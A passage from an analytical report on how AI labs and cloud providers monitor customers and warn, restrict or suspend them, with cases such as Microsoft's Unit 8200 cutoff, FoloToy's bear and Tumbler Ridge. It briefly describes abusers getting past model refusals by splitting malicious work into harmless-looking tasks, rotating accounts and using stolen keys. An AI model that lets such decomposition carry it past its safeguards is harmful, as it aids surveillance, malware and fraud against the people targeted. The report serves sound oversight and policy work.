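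NSO's main difficulty was that a background check on a government reveals little about whom a particular agency will spy on next year. The company said it could not see its customers' targets in normal operation, and it relied on their cooperation when it investigated. A lab that hosts its own model can find out much more if it keeps enough data and someone reviews it. The number of applicants it rejects would still be weak evidence that its screening works, because that number reflects the business the lab turned down, not what its remaining customers do.

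### What the Project Nimbus contract reportedly gave away

A supplier can also give up its leverage by contract. Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, reported that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaches their terms of service. The investigation drew on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract.

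A second reported clause applies if a foreign court or police force obtains Israeli data and forbids the company to reveal this. The company must then send Israel a payment whose amount identifies the foreign country, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Both companies told The Guardian that they do not evade their legal obligations.

Google had described the contract very differently in 2024. A spokesperson told the news site The Intercept that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply" with Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy (*Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*). She said the work was not aimed at sensitive military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment.

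Both accounts could be accurate. A contract can require a ministry to follow Google's rules and also stop Google from acting when the ministry breaks them. In that case p is close to zero, because Google would have to breach the contract to restrict the service. Google could still argue with officials, refuse to sell them new services or decline to renew, but the published policy would no longer help anyone harmed in the meantime. The Pentagon has since demanded unrestricted terms from an AI lab.

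### Signs of an empty clause

Few contracts rule out enforcement so openly, but many make it unlikely. Suppose a lab's contract with the debt collector says only that the collector must obey the law and that the lab may terminate the contract if it doesn't. A debt charity then writes to the lab to complain that the collector is making false threats of arrest.

If nobody at the lab is responsible for the clause, the letter may stay in a sales inbox. The lab should therefore keep an internal record alongside the contract that names who handles complaints about the account and who can restrict it without the sales team's consent.

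The lab also needs a right to information, because without one the collector can deny any wrongdoing and refuse to show the messages it sent. The contract should require the collector to keep records, answer questions by a deadline, and hand over the relevant records after a credible complaint. It should also let the lab restrict the account if the collector doesn't reply.

Termination is a poor sanction on its own because a manager is unlikely to end a profitable contract over a single unproven complaint, and the collector knows this. Anthropic's policy also allows it to warn customers, slow their use or suspend them. With similar terms, the manager could block the collector's automated messages on the day the letter arrived and restore them once someone had checked the scripts.

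## Finding out what customers do

The lab would learn something from the debt charity's letter that its own systems might never detect, because a message that threatens arrest is worded much the same whether the threat is true or false. Most monitoring of AI services begins with classifiers, models that score each prompt or reply for signs of forbidden content. Suppliers also need other sources of information, because each source misses something.

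| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Forbidden content, within seconds | Intent, and harm that depends on facts outside the text |
| Account and payment signals | Shared cards or addresses, sudden jumps in use, banned customers who return | Misuse by a properly registered company with steady traffic |
| Human review | Context, such as a client's permission for a security test | Anything the supplier did not keep or nobody flagged |
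| Aggregate usage analysis | Patterns across many conversations or accounts | Rare or one-off abuse |
| Staff reports | What a customer told a salesperson or engineer | Customers who sign up online and never talk to anyone |
| Outside researchers | How a product behaves in tests, and who runs it | Private prompts and internal systems |
| Journalists | Leaked documents and insiders' accounts | Anything no source will disclose |
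| Complaints | The harm itself | Which model was involved, and victims who don't know AI was used |

Outside tips can expose abuse that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that wrote pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of it read like a local journalist's work, and Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who generated fake grassroots tweets 50 at a time. Microsoft began its review of the Israeli unit after press reports. It relied on its own business records because it would not read the customer's content.

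Abusers also divide their work so that no single request reveals the misuse. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets hid the purpose of its software and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. To detect this kind of misuse, a lab has to compare requests over time. Anthropic has used a tool called Clio to find patterns in large volumes of conversations, alongside its classifiers.

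Suspicious activity on a customer's account can be someone else's. Thieves who break into a company's cloud account may run models at its expense, and some try to raise its usage limits, according to *Resource Hijacking*, from Amazon Web Services. The traffic then appears under the victim's name. The supplier should help that customer secure its account, since the customer has no misconduct to correct.

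### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.1% of 999,900 = about 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 1,000) = about 9%

A lab that banned every flagged account would cut off more than ten innocent customers for each abuser. It should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and have a person review the case before imposing anything more than a short suspension. Someone other than the first reviewer should hear any appeal.

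Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and mistakenly uphold 5% of the false alarms. About 86 abusive accounts and 50 innocent ones stay flagged, so 63% of the remaining flags are right. But the lab now misses 14 abusers instead of five, and it is about to punish the innocent customers who are still flagged. Reviewing all the original flags would also take one person about 14 weeks, at half an hour each.

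Concentrating on high-risk customers helps more. If the lab checked 1,000 accounts in high-risk fields and 50 were abusive, the same detector would produce about 48 correct flags and one false alarm. The lab can identify these customers through the checks it makes before a sale.

False alarms add up when a detector checks each request separately. If errors are independent and affect 0.1% of requests, an innocent customer that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, false alarms cluster among people whose jobs involve disturbing material. AWS cites police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes on people in crisis.

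According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a customer to ask about suspicious use, and may suspend the customer if it doesn't reply. This gives an innocent customer a chance to explain itself, but only if someone there reads the email.

### Zero data retention and customer-held keys

Under zero data retention, a classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but nobody can review the request later or compare it with others. Some suppliers stop monitoring altogether. The French lab Mistral exempts customers with zero data retention from abuse monitoring on its API, according to terms recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies.

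Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule took effect in June 2026. Business customers could no longer have zero retention if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's strongest model with extra safeguards, or Mythos 5, the restricted version. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work, and that espionage campaigns may be visible only across many requests.

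A German user quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) called the rule "a deal breaker". Microsoft, which sells Claude models to its own customers, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy, according to Newswav's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated tools look for patterns across related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company then learns the type and severity of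 the suspected misuse, but its staff can't read the content. A customer that appeals can choose to show it to them.

In September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and restored zero retention for eligible customers until the system was ready. The company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. These buyers had enough leverage to change a lab's safety policy in about three months. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse and stolen credentials. Any flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

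Anthropic's arrangement works well when a thief has stolen a bank's access key, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It works much less well when the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse. A warehouse operator that used the model to identify union organisers would be investigating itself, and software that looks for cyberattacks and biological weapons might never flag this use. OpenAI's design is better in this respect because OpenAI also receives a signal. But its staff cannot check the signal against the messages, which is a serious handicap if most flags are wrong.

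### Resellers and isolated networks

A lab that sees only a reseller's total traffic could require the reseller to tag each customer's requests with a separate code that doesn't reveal the customer's name. If the lab then saw a suspicious pattern in the requests under one code, it could ask the reseller who the customer is.

When a model runs on an isolated network, the lab may receive no traffic data. It then has to rely on the customer's logs and what the customer chooses to tell it, so it may know very little about how an army, for example, uses its model. The lab can negotiate for regular summaries or an inspector with the right security clearance, but it needs to do so before the model is installed.

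### Who watches on the cloud marketplaces

When a lab sells its model through a cloud provider, each company might assume that the other is monitoring what customers do. As of late 2026, how they divide this work depends on both the cloud and the model.

| Model and marketplace | Who looks for misuse | Whose staff may read flagged content | What reaches the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or replies |
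| OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, with automated tools | Nobody, as a rule | No prompts or replies |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Google | Prompts and replies |
| OpenAI's newest models on Google Cloud | Google and OpenAI | Google | Logged data, for automated analysis |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Flagged content, classifier scores and identifiers |
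| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless the customer has an exemption | No prompts or replies |

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's marketplace for models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic requires human review for access to the Fable models on Bedrock, but that AWS does the reviewing and keeps the content for up to 30 days. Previously, in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and replies to Anthropic. AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag for OpenAI's proprietary models, and keeps nothing for some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

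If the debt collector used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic could look up last month's messages when the charity complained. They would depend on the collector's own records, so a contractual right to see them matters most where monitoring is weakest. AWS's published rules also do not mention telling a lab which customers AWS has suspended, so a company that loses its Bedrock account might be able to open one with the lab directly. AWS and the lab could agree to exchange the names of suspended customers, within the limits of privacy law.

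Google Cloud logs all prompts and replies for the models it calls "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and OpenAI's newest models. Both Google and the lab may run automated tools on the logs. Customers must agree to share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5, although Anthropic said in guidance in the summer that the data would stay in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic analyses the data there.

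For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and it exempts customers with a master agreement by default, which large customers typically have. Microsoft lets some managed customers apply to turn off storage and human review for OpenAI models, though automated checks may continue. Large customers may have good reasons for secrecy, but a police force or a multinational can do more harm than a hobbyist. These exemptions leave suppliers knowing less about some of their most powerful customers.

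Buyers on Microsoft's marketplace, Foundry, pay Microsoft for Claude, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that when the model runs on Microsoft's servers, the content Anthropic keeps for review stays there, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Of the arrangements in the table, this one makes it clearest which company is responsible for monitoring.

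### What the labs' threat reports show

Labs publish some of their findings. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations and six weapons cases. Two linked Iranian surveillance units used 16 accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines for fake news. A French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites.

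These figures show that the labs find serious abuse, but not what share of it they find. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warned that they were not typical. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but it included only bans for which it had enough detail. A better account of monitoring would include how many flags a lab investigated and how many innocent customers it suspended. Labs may also report little about misuse on clouds that don't share content with them.

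Anthropic rarely reports how long the abuse ran before anyone noticed. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. In the French case, the fake news sites published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped in December or later, so the French operation probably continued for at least another 11 weeks. Anthropic called the disruption early because the sites had not yet built a real audience.

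A lab can lose its leverage by acting late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working. A ban while the software was still being built might have stopped or slowed the project. The median time from first abuse to restriction would therefore be one of the most useful figures a lab could publish.

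Anthropic does report some failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, who got further by breaking the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

### What factory inspectors missed

Other industries have relied on inspections for decades, with mixed results. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety, after a local subcontractor inspected the factory. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but an inspector should have caught the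 blocked escape routes. Auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi building that collapsed the next year.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits to find what affects how many violations auditors report. Auditors reported fewer if they had inspected the factory before, if the team had less experience or training, if all its members were men, and if the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit. These are correlations from ordinary audits, so differences among the factories may explain part of the pattern.

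*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) provides stronger evidence about incentives, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made all the auditing changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

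If a lab lets a reseller choose and pay the auditor who reviews the reseller's checks on its customers, the lab should expect a flattering report. It would do better to choose the auditor itself, change auditors regularly and repeat a sample of the checks. Letting customers investigate flags on their own accounts is even riskier, unless someone else occasionally checks their conclusions.

### The privacy case against more monitoring

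People tell AI models about their illnesses, legal problems and political views. If a supplier stores these conversations, hackers can steal them and governments can demand them. InfoQ reported that the security researcher Chris Farris raised the concern that US authorities could seek European customers' data from Anthropic. People may also stop asking sensitive questions if they think someone is reading. Lawyers and doctors may have a legal duty not to share client or patient data with any other company.

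Farris also objected on commercial grounds to monitoring by the lab. Securosis, the firm where he works, argued that companies had used Bedrock because it kept their prompts away from the labs. On this view, a cloud that passes prompts to the labs loses its value as a neutral intermediary.

Suppliers reply that they can monitor customers without having people read everything. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, staff cannot open stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or the law requires the company to keep it. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys.

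These limits answer part of the objection by reducing the number of people who can see a conversation. But a court can still order access during the 30 days, and a reviewer may still read the messages of the innocent customers behind most false alarms. Retention is easier to justify for models that could help with a major cyberattack than for a chatbot that writes shopping lists. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it limited the rule to its most capable models.

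A supplier can get evidence from complaints without having access to private messages, but the people affected have to know where to complain. A supplier could require deployers to tell people which company's model they use and how to contact that company. A debtor who received a false threat of arrest could then send the message directly to the lab.

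## Warning, restricting and suspending a customer

Once a debtor has shown the lab a false threat of arrest, the lab has to decide what to do about the debt collector's account. Its options range from sending the collector a question to closing the account immediately. More severe options usually put more pressure on the customer but also do more damage to anyone who relies on the service for harmless purposes.

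| Step | What the lab could do about the debt collector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask who wrote the message and request the script behind it | The collector learns of the complaint and can hide records |
| Warning | Name the broken rule and the consequence of breaking it again | The collector can ignore it if the lab rarely follows through |
| Corrective plan with a deadline | Require new scripts within 14 days, then check samples | The threats may continue in the meantime |
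| Feature or rate limits | Block automated messages, or cap the number per day | The collector may find a way around the limit |
| Partial suspension | Close the account that sends messages but leave the one that does bookkeeping | The collector may move the work to the open account |
| Full suspension | Close every account | The lab has nothing left to withdraw |
| Notice to authorities | Give the evidence to the consumer regulator | An innocent customer may face an investigation |

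Steps short of suspension work only if they are specific. The lab should quote the offending message, ask for particular records, and give the date on which it will restrict the account if it gets no answer. A corrective plan also needs a test that the debt collector can't rig, so the lab should choose which messages to check. If debtors paid because of a false threat, the plan should require the collector to tell them the truth and refund them.

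Notifying authorities is the last step in the table, but a lab can do it earlier. It can report the collector to a regulator while still negotiating a plan, and a threat to someone's life may justify calling the police before doing anything else.

### Where to start on the ladder

The main reason to start with a warning is that the evidence may be weak. In the earlier example, only about 9% of the detector's flags were right. The customer may also be unaware of what its software is doing and, once warned, fix the problem within a day. Finally, a lab's leverage depends on having something left to withdraw, so after a full suspension it has little to use except an offer to restore access.

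A supplier should start with a restriction or suspension, rather than a warning, if the harm is severe, imminent or impossible to undo, if the customer has ignored earlier warnings, or if a warning would give the customer time to finish the harmful work. For instance, the consultant who was building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service could have used a warning period to move the work to local models.

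A rough calculation can help when a lab is unsure whether to suspend a customer during an investigation. Let q be the probability that the complaint is true, H the harm that the suspension would prevent if it is true, and C the harm that the suspension would do if it is false. On average, suspending does more good than harm when

q × H > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (H + C)

If H and C are equal, the lab needs to be more than 50% sure to suspend the customer. If H is 20 times C, about 5% is enough. If a flag has a 9% chance of being right, a suspension makes sense only if H is more than about ten times C.

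Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula is still useful. H includes only the harm that the suspension would prevent, so it may be small even for severe abuse if the customer can switch to another supplier in minutes. The lab can also reduce C by reviewing the case quickly, which makes it reasonable to suspend on weaker evidence.

### Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military's cloud use

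Microsoft faced these choices with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Internal Microsoft data linked several subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to a later AP story carried by SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

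Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

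Three months later, on 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked company documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects before it used Azure and those of millions of people afterwards, and its goal was "a million calls an hour".

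Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer described searching the recordings for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day. An intelligence source said staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed what the audio files were. Microsoft responded that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. The Business and Human Rights Resource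 Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, sent to employees on 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, said the investigators had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not opened the ministry's files. He said they had found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, including records of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

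Microsoft therefore partially suspended service by disabling certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It did so seven weeks after the newspaper report, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

The second review found its evidence in business records, so the first might have found some of it too. But the first mainly examined whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people, while the second investigated a specific allegation about one unit, one type of data and one country. Reviewers who know only that a customer may be doing harm should therefore start by asking what the customer stores, how much, and why it needs so much.

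### Microsoft's reasoning and its critics

Smith based the decision on two principles. Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and it does not read customers' content in an investigation like this one. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without reading its customer's content.

These principles support a narrow response. Microsoft had evidence about particular services, so it disabled those and kept providing others, including cybersecurity for Israel. Cutting off everything could have left hospitals or power companies exposed to cyberattacks, endangering Israeli civilians who had no part in the surveillance.

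Some of Microsoft's workers thought the response was much too small. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the campaign No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired after protests, called it a "significant and unprecedented win". But he said it affected only a few services to one unit and left most of the military's contract in place. Microsoft declined to tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

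A more serious accusation is that Microsoft helped the ministry move evidence out of Europe. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft's compliance with EU privacy law. Citing screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers, the group alleged that the ministry began moving huge amounts of surveillance data to Israel the day after the August report. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group also claimed that Microsoft made the transfer possible by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move, and that Microsoft opened its inquiry only after the transfer was over.

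Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded" the investigation. The first point is strong, because a cloud provider that could withhold a customer's files would be dangerous to all its customers. But declining to raise a transfer limit is much milder than withholding files, and Microsoft's reply, as The Irish Times reported it, did not address the limits. If the allegation is true, Microsoft raised the customer's transfer limit when it should have frozen it.

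The Irish regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion based on Microsoft's latest annual revenue at the time. Microsoft expected to earn far less than that from Unit 8200, hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents from 2023 reported by +972 Magazine.

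Others object because they are concerned about the power of technology companies. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that companies can be a useful check on state surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But he warns that a supplier must be extremely careful before cutting off an agency that stores sensitive data with it, since agencies may otherwise stop relying on private companies. He also asks where Microsoft would draw the line if it objected to the surveillance itself, since the unit might also be using Word or Excel. He proposes a clear public policy on forbidden uses. With such a policy, the ministry would have known the limits and outsiders could have judged whether Microsoft kept to them.

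### What the cutoff achieved

There is no public evidence that the cutoff reduced the surveillance of Palestinians. The recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, had left the Netherlands in early August, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment. Its Project Nimbus contract with Israel reportedly bars it from restricting the government's use of its services.

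An Israeli security official told AP anonymously that the move would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. An official would have reason to say this even if the damage were serious, but the claim is plausible because Israeli news outlets reported that the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data. One source familiar with the project also said that Azure cost much more than buying servers would have. However, the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own servers could not store so much audio, so the move may have caused undisclosed delays or expense.

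Microsoft has said that its investigation led the customer to store the data with another provider. But if the transfer began on 7 August, more than a week before Microsoft announced the investigation, the newspaper report is a more likely cause. In the terms of the Guiding Principles, Microsoft stopped supplying some of the means for the harm but had little leverage over the unit's conduct.

The cutoff also didn't cover other services that may affect Palestinians' rights. The Irish complaint alleges that Azure hosts critical parts of a system Israel uses to control Palestinians' movement (Law Society Gazette, *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, 2025). On 7 December 2026 two groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch privacy regulator to act on the system's app, Al-Munasseq, which Palestinians have to use to apply for permission to travel for work, family visits or medical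 care. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International examined material from a Microsoft whistleblower and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services.

The app is a harder case than the stored phone calls. If Microsoft shut it off overnight, a patient who needed a permit to reach a hospital might have no way to apply. Before setting a date for withdrawing the service, Microsoft could instead press the ministry to collect less data, stop sharing it with intelligence agencies, and offer a way to apply without the app.

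The strongest argument for the cutoff is that it set a precedent. It was the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. Before then, a government might reasonably have assumed that a large cloud provider would never enforce its terms against an army. A customer that now thinks enforcement is more likely may be more careful, so the cutoff could prevent harm elsewhere even if it prevented none in Gaza. But governments may instead demand contracts that rule out suspension, or build their own data centres.

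In June 2026 Microsoft announced that Covington had finished its work and that the findings had not changed. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* sets out five steps:

1. better reviews before it signs national security contracts;
2. closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances in other countries;
3. regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how it applies them as a project or conflict changes;
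4. more guidance for employees on what the policies mean in practice;
5. more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously.

The third step might have caught a storage project that kept growing after a war began. The fifth could matter even more, because employees working with the unit could recognise what it was storing more easily than the lawyers could. The second step addresses the related problem that an employee with a foreign security clearance may be unsure what they can tell their own employer.

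The five steps do not commit Microsoft to checking whether the military resumed the surveillance under another subscription. The summary is only a few pages long and does not name the disabled services. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), a coalition of legal groups accused Microsoft in December 2026 of breaking a promise to publish its full findings, and demanded an independent investigation of all its contracts with the Israeli government. The groups argue that the contracts contribute to atrocities, a more serious charge than being linked to them. Shareholders have also pressed Microsoft for more oversight.

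### The AI teddy bear

OpenAI acted much faster against FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear. The consumer group PIRG published its findings on the bear on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI's rules forbid any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18". OpenAI told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that it monitors and enforces these rules for every developer, but it did not explain why PIRG had found the problem first.

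The quick suspension was reasonable. A child could have been hurt at any time, and nobody depends on a talking bear, so H was much larger than C in the formula. The suspension also seems to have had some effect. FoloToy had planned to withdraw only Kumma, but had stopped selling all its toys by the time OpenAI confirmed the suspension. PIRG's report was causing bad publicity at the same time, so we can't tell how much the suspension contributed.

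FoloToy resumed sales just as the Christmas shopping season was starting, after a safety audit it described as "a full week of rigorous review". Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that most of the improvement seemed to come from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access.

FoloToy had an alternative to OpenAI even before its website named ByteDance's platform. Landymore reported that the bear could also run on a model from the French lab Mistral, and that in tests with this model the bear explained where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. OpenAI could therefore stop its own model from talking to children about sex, but only FoloToy could make the bear safe, by testing it with every model it offered.

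OpenAI would have had more leverage if it had published conditions for restoring FoloToy's access. It could have required an independent laboratory to repeat PIRG's conversations with the bear, including the long ones, which lasted up to an hour. It could also have asked FoloToy to contact parents who had already bought the bear. FoloToy wanted OpenAI's newest models before Christmas, so it would have had good reason to agree.

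The suspension also did little about other toys. In March 2026 PIRG reported finding more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, although OpenAI's policies say the system isn't suitable for children to use directly. PIRG's researchers built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. After the first case, OpenAI could have searched its customer list for other toy makers and asked each for test results.

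### The Tumbler Ridge account

Banning a user sometimes does almost nothing to reduce the danger. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to harm others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

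OpenAI had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write violent fiction, or write in anger about things they would never do, and an unexpected visit from armed police can itself harm a troubled teenager. Users who feared being reported might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it would then have no chance to direct them to help.

But the ban only kept the shooter from using that account to plan violence. The shooter could still attack someone without using ChatGPT, and the ban made it harder for OpenAI to notice if the danger grew. The shooter later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the shooter's name.

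Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later. The police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health calls and had once removed guns from the home. A report might have added little, or it might have led someone to look again.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new rules it would have reported the account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

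A lab shouldn't require a threat to be "imminent" before reporting a user to the police, because it sees only part of a person's life and will rarely learn the date of an attack. A better test would be whether a trained reviewer believes the user may really intend to hurt someone. Signs of this include a named target, access to weapons, and repeated planning over several days. If the reviewers disagree, as OpenAI's employees reportedly did, the lab could consult an outside specialist in threat assessment within hours. It should send the police only the relevant messages, and record its reasons when it decides not to report someone.

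### Acting sooner and checking afterwards

Microsoft and OpenAI learned of the surveillance and the unsafe toy, respectively, from outsiders. The Israeli unit had been working with Microsoft's engineers since early 2022, more than three years before the cutoff. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge account itself, eight months before the attack, but did not pass on what it knew. A supplier can lose time between a first suspicion and a decision, so as soon as a serious complaint arrives, it should preserve its own logs and billing records and refuse to raise the customer's limits.

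A supplier should also define a restriction by the forbidden use instead of the account where it found that use. If Microsoft's restriction covered bulk storage of civilians' calls on every subscription the ministry held, moving the recordings to another subscription would be a new breach. Suppliers can watch for this without reading any files, because thousands of terabytes are hard to miss in a storage bill.

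A customer that has another supplier ready is much harder to deal with. Before suspending the customer, the first supplier should ask where the work will go and whether anyone there would object to it. If it would go to a rival with weaker rules, a corrective plan may protect people better than a suspension, provided the customer takes the plan seriously.

Finally, the supplier should check what happened after it acted. Thirty days after FoloToy's return, OpenAI could have bought one of the toy bears and asked it about matches. Microsoft can't inspect Amazon's servers, but it could ask the groups that first reported the surveillance whether their sources have seen any change.

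## When the customer is a powerful government

Microsoft had little to fear from Israel's defence ministry when it restricted the ministry's cloud services. A supplier whose customer is its own government is in a weaker position. If a lab suspends a debt collector's access, the collector can complain, sue or find another model. A government can also change the law and use powers unrelated to the contract, such as investigations or bans on dealing with other buyers.

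A government can also classify what it does with a product. Outsiders can't buy a military intelligence system and test it, which is how they exposed the talking bear. Even the supplier's staff may need a security clearance to learn how the government uses their product.

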